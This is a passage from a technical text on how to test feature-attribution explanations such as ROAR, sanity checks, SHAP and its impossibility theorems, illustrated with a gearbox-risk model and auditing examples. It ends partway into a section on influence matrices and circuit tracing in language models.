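### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test picture, they removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures and measured the networks' accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy was supposed to indicate a better ranking.

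"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The test deliberately reversed the correct ranking, so the useless features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

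Hooker and colleagues tested three popular methods on three large collections of photographs: plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients on the path from a reference input to the case). All three did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than a filter that finds edges without using the network. Two other methods did far better. Both make estimates from noisy copies of the picture, then one averages the squares of those estimates and the other takes their variance.

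Part of this ranking may reflect the shape of the explanations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing its own explanations improved their ROAR results. Song, Cha and Seo investigated the effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest version 2026). When they removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 28% when they instead removed one random rectangle of the same size. Neither choice contains any information about the model, but the rectangle would look like the much better explanation under ROAR.

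Song and colleagues then blurred the explanations from several methods before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about a model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's distortions. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, unless the comparison accounts for the explanation's smoothness.

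Another disadvantage of ROAR for auditors is that it tests new models instead of the one under audit. Song and colleagues prove that an explanation with no information about the model can score better than an informative one. For example, vibration might predict failures in a plant's records while a badly trained model relies on age. Deleting vibration would make any newly trained model less accurate, so an explanation that always named vibration would score better than the correct one, which names age. Retraining may help researchers compare methods over many models, but it cannot establish why one purchased model raised an alarm, and the buyer often cannot retrain that model.

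### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanations before and after. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. They reasoned that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on random diagnoses instead of the real ones, it can't explain how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

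Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures looked almost the same with random weights as with trained ones. The pictures still looked reasonable to a person because they outlined the object, much as an edge detector would.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they ignored the signs of the contributions, the explanations before and after randomisation remained similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost at once. Anyone who reports a pass on this test should also report which similarity measure they used.

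Later work has weakened some of these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images used, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised starting the randomisation at the output layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites such shortcomings and uses randomisation only as a complementary check.

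Researchers still use the test because it takes little computation and can expose an explanation that ignores the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight in a network and compared explanations for 100 photographs. The regions selected before and after overlapped by only about 4%, where 100% would mean identical regions. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on what the network learned, but not that they describe it correctly, since a program that drew random regions would also pass.

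The supplier's false gearbox table would fail this test if the supplier had given weight to age out of habit, because the weight would stay the same after random numbers replaced the model's coefficients. But if the supplier's software computed the false weight from the coefficients with the wrong formula, the weight would change and the table would pass.

### Models with known reasons

A more direct approach is to build a model whose reasons are known and check whether the explanation matches them. The gearbox formula and the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to identify wolves by the snow in the picture are both models of this kind. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. For the same picture, a faithful explanation must highlight the digit for the first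 network and the shape for the second, so a method that simply outlines every object fails. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this test.

An engineer could adapt this test for a plant by adding a fake sensor, whose readings reveal the outcome, to a copy of the records and then retraining a copy of the model on them. Scrambling the fake readings should then ruin the retrained model's accuracy, which would confirm that the model depends on them. If the contribution matrix does not rank the fake sensor first, something is wrong with the explanation method or its settings.

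This approach gives a clear answer only for the copy, not for the model in service. A fake sensor that gives away the outcome is much easier to find than a subtle interaction among 30 real ones. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to reject a method, but passing is only modest evidence for it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the true importance of the features is typically unavailable in real applications.

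### Stability under small changes

Another family of tests is based on the assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues that adds a constant to the input without changing the decision. An explanation method fails the test if its explanation changes significantly.

Changing the unit of temperature can change its contribution to a model's score without changing the score itself. Suppose the score is 0.01 times the oil temperature in degrees Celsius, so that oil at 80 °C scores 0.8. Gradient × input gives temperature a contribution of 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. If the sensor reports kelvins and the model subtracts 273.15, the score is still 0.8, but the contribution becomes 0.01 × 353.15, or about 3.5. The Shapley value with a reference of 20 °C is 0.6 in both units, provided the reference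 is converted too.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies a related test to a network's internal numbers. The test changes those numbers without changing what the network computes, then checks whether conclusions based on gradients, such as which parts to remove, stay the same.

Explanations can also vary when nothing changes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated SHAP runs on the same case and found disagreement that persisted even with better estimation methods. A confident prediction did not guarantee a consistent explanation, so an operator can't infer from a score near 1 that the row beside it is reliable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* attributes stability to the combination of model and explanation method, and cites medical-imaging research in which reproducibility across network types was consistently low. A supplier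 who changes the type of network therefore has to test stability again.

A table with the same row for every gearbox would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. An explanation may also be correct even though it is unstable, if the model's behavior changes abruptly, for example when the temperature crosses the gearbox model's threshold for high temperature.

### Testing a matrix by its singular values

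*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* measures both an explanation's stability and its sensitivity to the output. It analyses an influence matrix for a single case, in which each column divides one output among the inputs. The matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure how strongly it amplifies signals in different directions.

If σ₁, the largest singular value of the explainability matrix, is large, the explanation can amplify noise, so stability is 1/σ₁. If every other singular value is near zero, all the outputs have almost the same explanation, apart from its scale. Sensitivity therefore includes all the singular values and is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The combined score is stability times sensitivity.

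The table shows four explanations of a model with two outputs, "bearing fault" and "overheating". The pairs are the shares of vibration and temperature.

| Bearing fault (V, T) | Overheating (V, T) | Singular values | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 and 0.8 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5 and 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |
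| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 and 0.8 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The score penalises the explanation that treats both outputs alike and the one with large shares that cancel. But the last explanation, which is the first with vibration and temperature swapped, scores as well as the first, even though at most one of them can be right. The singular values depend only on the matrix, so they can't be used to check whether its entries match the model. The score is also always 1 for a model with a single output, like the gearbox model.

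The paper's experiments compared the combined score with pixel-flipping. For a network that reads handwritten digits, both measures put Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, well ahead of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The two measures favored different LRP settings for ImageNet photographs, where the combined score was best with a smoothing parameter of 0.04 and pixel-flipping with 0.3. The researchers advise caution in drawing general conclusions from any particular test. Their analysis is useful for detecting noisy or indiscriminate explanations, but an auditor still needs a test that runs the model.

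### When methods disagree

In practice, people often compare explanation methods with one another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction. The methods often disagreed for 21 of the 25, which Krishna's team called the disagreement problem. Most interviewees said two methods disagreed if they gave different top features, or if the order of those features or the direction of their effects differed. All but one thought the sizes of the contributions were not directly comparable between methods.

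Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The remaining two compare how the explanations order features that the user selects. On all six measures, the three methods for gearbox 1 agree about vibration and temperature, although the values in their cells differ in size.

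The methods agreed much less on real models. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on a neural network trained on seven features from the records of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. On a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs divided into large patches, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

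In an online study with about two dozen practitioners, 86% of the responses on how to resolve disagreements between explanation methods were either arbitrary rules, such as using a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing what to do. An auditor cannot rely on such a rule, because the favourite method may be the wrong one.

Two suppliers' explanations can disagree without either being wrong, for example because they used different reference inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. This applies to Shapley values and gradients, which measure different things, but a supplier's table that gives weight to a feature the model ignores is still faulty. The auditor should first check that the methods used the same model version, case, output and reference, and then test any remaining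 conflict by running the model.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that different methods agree about it, and how to adjust the amount of disagreement. Two methods can also share a mistake, such as treating related sensor readings as independent. Theorems show limits on how well any single method can describe every kind of model, so a vote among methods can't replace testing.

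Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and found that models with matching predictions could still have different contributions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption under which this would count against the method, namely that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. But predictions may match only on the cases that somebody has checked. Consider this alternative gearbox model:

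g = 0.1 + 0.5V + 0.2T + 0.2V(1 − A)

The second model gives the same scores as the original for all four gearboxes, but it adds 0.2 for high vibration in a new gearbox instead of for high vibration with hot oil. Its Shapley row for gearbox 2 is (0.6, 0, −0.1), while the original's is (0.5, 0, 0). The rows should differ because the two models would score an old gearbox with high vibration and hot oil differently.

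### What a passing score supports

The gearbox matrix of Shapley values is small enough to test completely. Gearboxes 1, 2 and 3 each have two features that differ from the reference (0, 0, 0), and gearbox 4 has one, so there are ten possible deletions of one or two features. The matrix predicts the effects of eight deletions exactly and the other two with an error of 0.1.

For gearbox 1's row, the overseer can say that deleting vibration or temperature changes this model version's score by an amount within 0.1 of the cell's value, relative to this reference. The overseer can also say that vibration matters more to the score than temperature. The test does not show that high vibration causes gearboxes to fail, or that cooling the oil would protect this one, because the engineer changed only a number in the model's input.

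A column needs evidence from many cases. The age column contains only zeros, but that might be an accident of which four gearboxes are in the table. The engineer can settle this by running the model with both ages for each of the four combinations of vibration and temperature. The score never changes, so the overseer can say that the model ignores age. Continuous sensor readings have too many combinations to try, so the engineer has to test a random sample. If 300 random cases all pass, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar cases would fail. In a plant with 10,000 alarms a year, almost 100 could still have a misleading entry in the column.

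For the whole matrix, the overseer can report the share of tested cases that passed, the tolerance, the largest error, the model version, the reference and the range of inputs. A pass does not make the model safe or carry over to a retrained version. For the gearbox matrix, the average error over the ten deletions is only 0.02, but the largest error is more informative because both errors concern gearbox 1, which has the highest score and is the one an operator is most likely to ask about.

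## What feature contributions cannot show

An engineer can draw a false conclusion from a contribution matrix even after testing every cell and finding no errors. The matrix shows each feature's share of the score, but readers often also want to know whether a small change would lower the score, whether the model relies on a forbidden characteristic, or what makes gearboxes fail.

### The effect of a small change

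Suppose a gearbox model uses the oil temperature in degrees instead of a yes/no feature. The oil is at 80 °C, and an operator wants to know whether cooling it to 75 °C would lower the score. The table shows three models the plant might have, with oil at 20 °C as the reference and everything else held constant.

| Model | Score at 20 °C | Score at 75 °C | Score at 80 °C | Contribution of temperature at 80 °C | Effect of cooling to 75 °C |
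|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.05 |

Oil temperature has the same contribution in models A and B, but cooling the oil lowers the score in A and raises it in B, whose scores peak at 70 °C. Models A and C give identical scores from 50 °C upwards, and their contributions differ only because C also scores very cold oil as dangerous. An operator who sees only the contribution can't tell whether to cool the oil.

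Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: a case's contributions add up to its output minus the average reference output.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

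SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both linearity and completeness. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, linearity means that the other features can be ignored when calculating temperature's contribution. Completeness then makes that contribution equal to the temperature function's value at 80 °C minus its value at the reference. Anyone can therefore give the contribution any value by changing the function far from 80 °C, without changing how the model behaves near 80 °C.

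The theorem requires continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values. Some of the reference inputs must also lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Finally, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and their contributions do reveal the effect of a change.

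Under these conditions, suppose a user reads the contributions to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with temperature here" and "it falls". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the contributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

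The argument is weakest where it requires a guarantee for every model in the class, because training doesn't specifically select the least favourable one. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the contribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public data sets and tested whether feature contributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tables of measurements, as expected, because they use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained. No method did well on images, but each feature there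 was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does. The results for tables are more relevant to a plant.

SHAP values account for a difference from a reference and were never meant to predict small changes, but people use them to do so. Bilodeau's team cites an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Model C shows that a feature can have a value of zero and still have an effect.

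### Asking the model directly

The operator's question has an easy answer: run the model at 75 °C. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach themselves, and they work out how many runs it takes to find out whether a model reacts to a feature at all. With n runs at random points, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change of interest, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau's team needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. At one millisecond per run, that takes 20 seconds, but the computing time soon becomes prohibitive for a slow model or 30 sensors.

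The theorem therefore matters most to an auditor who receives a matrix without access to the model. A contract that promises "SHAP values for every alarm" gives the buyer much less than one that also lets the buyer run altered cases through the model. The matrix can still help an engineer decide which features to test first, as long as nobody skips a feature because its cell is zero.

### Weight on an irrelevant feature

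*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give weight to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to a relevant one.

Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. In gearbox 1, with a stopping threshold of 0.6, high vibration alone guarantees a stop, so vibration is relevant to the decision and temperature isn't.

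*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features. The following outputs reproduce the averages in its calculation.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. Whenever feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The reference is the average output over all four rows, 0.75. Fixing only feature 2 at 1 gives an average of 1.25.

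| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 1 determines the prediction but gets a contribution of 0, while the feature that makes no difference gets 0.25. Feature 1 gets 0 because its effects cancel when averaged. It would get 0.5 if measured against the single reference (0, 0) and −0.5 against (0, 1). An auditor who looked at several references separately would notice that feature 1 matters.

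The researchers also present a classifier with three features, one of which alone guarantees the predicted class. That feature scores 0, while the two irrelevant ones score 0.08 and −0.5. This example is less convincing because the calculation averages the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities. Explaining the probability of a class instead would avoid that problem. This objection does not apply to the two-feature model, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs.

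How often this happens in trained models is much less clear. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading cases exist for yes/no functions with any number of variables, but leaves their frequency to future research. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes a milder version of the criticism, that averaging over all subsets of features makes a contribution less local, even when the features are independent.

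### Repaired scores and their limits

An early critique, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé and colleagues now keep Shapley's formula but change its inputs. They give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, instead of using the average output. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They report a proof that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

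For gearbox 1, the repaired scores at the 0.6 threshold are 1 for vibration and 0 for temperature and age. At a threshold of 0.8, which the gearbox reaches only when vibration is high and the oil is hot, the scores are 0.5 for vibration, 0.5 for temperature and 0 for age. Like a rule matrix, these scores describe the decision. But they always add up to 1, so they no longer show how far the risk score is from the reference.

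Scores that always respect relevance are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks, but points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple types of classifier, so no such score can be fast in general unless P = NP. For complex models, the researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases. If the sample contains no gearbox with high vibration and cool oil, vibration will look sufficient at the 0.8 threshold, the same error as in the consultant's fitted rules.

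Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two is overstated. A low overlap shows that the two methods differ, but it is evidence against SHAP only for someone who already accepts relevance as the right standard.

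The best defence of Shapley values starts from the fact that, in the two-feature example, feature 2 is irrelevant only as long as feature 1 stays at 1. If feature 1 is a sensor that might be faulty, an engineer would want to know that the output could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on feature 2. Relevance also depends on how large a difference in output counts as a change. If the plant treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as equivalent, fixing feature 2 at 1 guarantees an equivalent output, just as fixing feature 1 at 1 does. Feature 2 then becomes relevant, and the repaired scores are 0.5 each.

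Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, also support their definition with the fact that changing as few features as possible to alter a prediction never involves changing an irrelevant one. This is a good reason to prefer relevance when an operator asks how to avoid a stop. It doesn't show that a comparison with the average case is wrong, and an investigator who asks why one gearbox scored higher than usual may need that comparison. A supplier should at least avoid describing a zero in a SHAP matrix as "not important to the decision".

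### Features that move together

Shapley values are also ambiguous when features are correlated. Consider the simple model f = V, which copies the vibration feature, V, and ignores age, A. In the plant's records, half of the gearboxes are old, and old gearboxes always have high vibration while new ones never do, so A always equals V. The row for an old gearbox with high vibration then has more than one possible set of Shapley values.

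The average score is 0.5 and this gearbox scores 1, so the contributions in its row must add up to 0.5. The calculation also needs the expected score when only A = 1 is known. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values use the average score among gearboxes that have A = 1, which is 1. Interventional Shapley values set A to 1 and draw V from all the records, whatever their value of A, which gives 0.5.

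| Shapley value | Value of knowing only V | Value of knowing only A | V | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional values can mislead, because the model never uses the second feature. A supplier's interventional values are easy to check for linear models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives each feature's contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Here that is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for V and 0 for A.

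Researchers disagree about which value to use. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values in almost all cases, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management, because calculating interventional values involves running the model on cases that never occur, which can produce implausibly large contributions.

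Changing the model in the example to V + 2V(1 − A) illustrates this concern. Every gearbox in the records keeps the same score, since V and A never differ there, but a new gearbox with high vibration would score 3. The interventional row for the old gearbox becomes 1 for vibration and −0.5 for age, although no recorded gearbox has scored above 1. The conditional row stays at 0.25 for each feature. For a mission-critical system, the interventional row could be a useful warning, because a new gearbox may one day start to vibrate. But an operator who doesn't know how the numbers are calculated would more likely conclude that age protects gearboxes.

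*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to realistic cases. This method can't separate two features that never differ. The only realistic gearbox with A = 1 also has V = 1, so age again receives a contribution of 0.25.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Loan applicants want to know why the model refused them, and in an experiment on loans, interventional values were more effective for changing the model's prediction. Biologists want to find the genes behind a disease, and conditional values identified more of the true genes when the model relied on only a few of several correlated ones. Interventional values recovered more of the true genes when the researchers instead trained a model that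 spread its weights over correlated genes, so changing the model can achieve some of what people expect from changing the explanation.

Interventional values are the more natural choice for the gearbox operator because they show what the installed model uses. Bilodeau's theorem still applies to them, so they don't guarantee which way the model's output will move when an input changes slightly.

### Looking for a forbidden proxy

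Now let V stand for an applicant's neighbourhood and A for ethnicity, which a lender may not use. Refusing loans by neighbourhood in order to exclude an ethnic group, a practice known as redlining, is a classic case of discrimination through a proxy. In the extreme case where neighbourhood and ethnicity always match, two very different models have these rows:

| Model | Conditional (neighbourhood, ethnicity) | Interventional (neighbourhood, ethnicity) |
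|---|---|---|
| Uses only neighbourhood | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Uses only ethnicity | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |

A lender who uses the proxy can truthfully report an interventional contribution of zero for ethnicity. Conditional values expose the link between the proxy and ethnicity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) presents this as an advantage for people looking for indirect influence. But conditional values can't show which of the two features the model uses, and they would also give weight to a harmless feature that happened to match. An auditor should ask for both the interventional and conditional rows. If ethnicity isn't in the records, neither row can reveal the proxy, and the auditor has to obtain ethnicity data elsewhere.

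Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, go further and call SHAP-based audits for proxies "provably unreliable" when features are correlated. They prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning it ranks every feature without ties. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, as the two lending models do, so a faithful ranking has to reverse the pair's order between them and is therefore unstable.

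Under one formula for gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, the feature that the first tree picks gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as an equally informative feature, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is more than five to one. In a survey of 77 public data sets, feature rankings were unstable in 68%.

Caraker and colleagues used a proof-checking program to verify the theorem. This confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a particular lender's data satisfy them. Their conclusion about audits is also too broad. If one training run produces a model that uses ethnicity and the next produces one that uses neighbourhood, audits that report different results for the two models are both correct. But an auditor can't approve the training procedure based on one model.

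One proposal is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP values and report ties between features that can't be separated. That gives a fair picture of what the data support, but only one of those models makes the decisions. An applicant refused by a model that used ethnicity would learn little about the refusal from an average that includes at least 24 other models.

### Causes in the world

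Even a perfect account of the model would not show what makes gearboxes fail. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining a natural phenomenon. Suppose two genes always vary together, and a model uses only one of them to predict a disease. An engineer checking the model cares only about the gene it uses, but a scientist studying the disease should treat both genes as equally important until an experiment separates their effects.

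Shapley values can mislead scientists about which features matter. Suppose an outcome occurs when feature 1 is present together with feature 2 or feature 3. In one example, the Shapley values, which measure how much each feature helps predict the outcome, are 0.65 for feature 1 and 0.15 each for features 2 and 3. When three copies of feature 1 are added, feature 1 and its copies get 0.15 each, while features 2 and 3 rise to 0.18 each and now rank highest. Engineers who suspect that vibration is causing a problem at a plant and install extra vibration sensors could make vibration look less important in the same way.

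Catav and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the most it improves prediction when added to any set of other features. Adding copies of a feature doesn't change its score. But the score measures association, so a warning light that always came on before a failure would score highly even though it didn't cause the failure.

To assign credit to causes, an analyst has to know or assume which features affect which. Bucur (2025) compares three conventions for a model that uses only one feature, which another feature partly causes. Suppose a heavy load increases vibration, and vibration is the only term in an additive model. Vibration is 0.6 above average, and the load causes 0.4 of the 0.6.

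| Convention | Load | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only what the model uses | 0 | 0.6 |
| Split the shared part evenly | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credit the root cause | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Interventional values follow the first convention and conditional values the second. The third is probably closest to how an accident investigator would think, but engineers have to specify that load drives vibration and not the reverse, because a matrix of past readings can't show which causes which. If they get the direction wrong, the contributions will still add up to 0.6.

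### Advice on what to change

Advice to an operator depends on both how the model scores the machine and how the machine works. In the original gearbox model, cooling the oil in gearbox 1 brings its score below a stopping threshold of 0.65, so the machine keeps running. If hot oil damages gears, cooling it also makes the machine safer. But if the heat is only a symptom of a failing bearing, cooling the oil hides the symptom while the bearing keeps wearing out.

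Changes to a machine also seldom affect only one feature. Reducing the load might lower both vibration and oil temperature, which would bring the score down to 0.1. No single cell in gearbox 1's row shows this drop, and someone who knew nothing about load wouldn't think to add the vibration and oil temperature cells together.

Before the plant acts on a contribution, an engineer should run the model on the readings the proposed action would actually produce. Someone who understands the gearbox also has to confirm that the action reduces the danger as well as the score. For cooling the oil, that probably means a bench test or evidence from earlier repairs, because the contribution matrix would be the same whether the heat was a cause or a symptom.

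## Influence matrices and written reasons in language models

Suppose the plant also uses a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, to turn maintenance logs into recommendations. A contribution matrix with one column per word would describe this model badly. "Vibration high, oil temperature normal" and "vibration normal, oil temperature high" contain the same words, but at a threshold of 0.6 only the first calls for a stop. The model also outputs a sequence of words, each with its own probability, rather than a single score. Much of what an auditor wants to know concerns steps inside the network that don't correspond to any word in the log.

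An influence matrix avoids the first two problems by covering one text at a time. The simplest kind relates input words to output words, and a more detailed kind also includes the model's internal steps.

### Input words and output words

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They produce one token at a time, and at each step they give every possible next token a probability. A token matrix has one row per input token and one column per output token. The deletion method fills in a cell by removing input token i and measuring how much less likely output token j becomes:

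cell(i, j) = ln p(j with the full input) − ln p(j without token i)

The output tokens before j stay the same in both runs. Suppose the log reads "Gearbox 4: vibration high, oil cool" and the model answers "Stop gearbox 4". If the probability of "Stop" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without the word "high", the cell is ln 4, or 1.39. With similar invented probabilities for the other words, part of the matrix might look like this:

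| Input token | "Stop" | "gearbox" | "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| "high" | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| "cool" | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The cell for "cool" is negative because the model is slightly more likely to write "Stop" when the log doesn't mention that the oil is cool. The sum of a row is that token's effect on the whole answer. Without "high", the model is a quarter as likely to give that answer.

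An operator could misread the zeros under "gearbox". Once the model has written "Stop", it will write "gearbox" for almost any log, so that column shows no influence from the log. A complete matrix also needs rows for earlier output tokens, because they influence later ones.

Gradient × input estimates the same influences without deleting any tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the token's cell is the sum of the results for those numbers. Gradient × input takes one backward pass per output token, while deletion takes one run per input token. Deletion has the same weaknesses here as with sensor readings, for example when the log mentions the vibration twice.

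The matrix can also be too large to read easily. A 3,000-token log and a 300-token answer give 900,000 cells, so an auditor would probably have to group tokens into sentences.

Even a perfect token matrix leaves out the steps between the prompt and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. A token matrix could show a large influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" either way, and it has no row for "Texas" because the word isn't in the prompt.

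### A readable replacement for part of the network

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a matrix with a row for each neuron would be hard to label. Lindsey and colleagues used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), that replaces the neurons with units that are easier to interpret.

Most current language models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. They call its units "features". These are internal features, unlike input features such as oil temperature. Only a few are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas.

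At layer l, the transcoder computes

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

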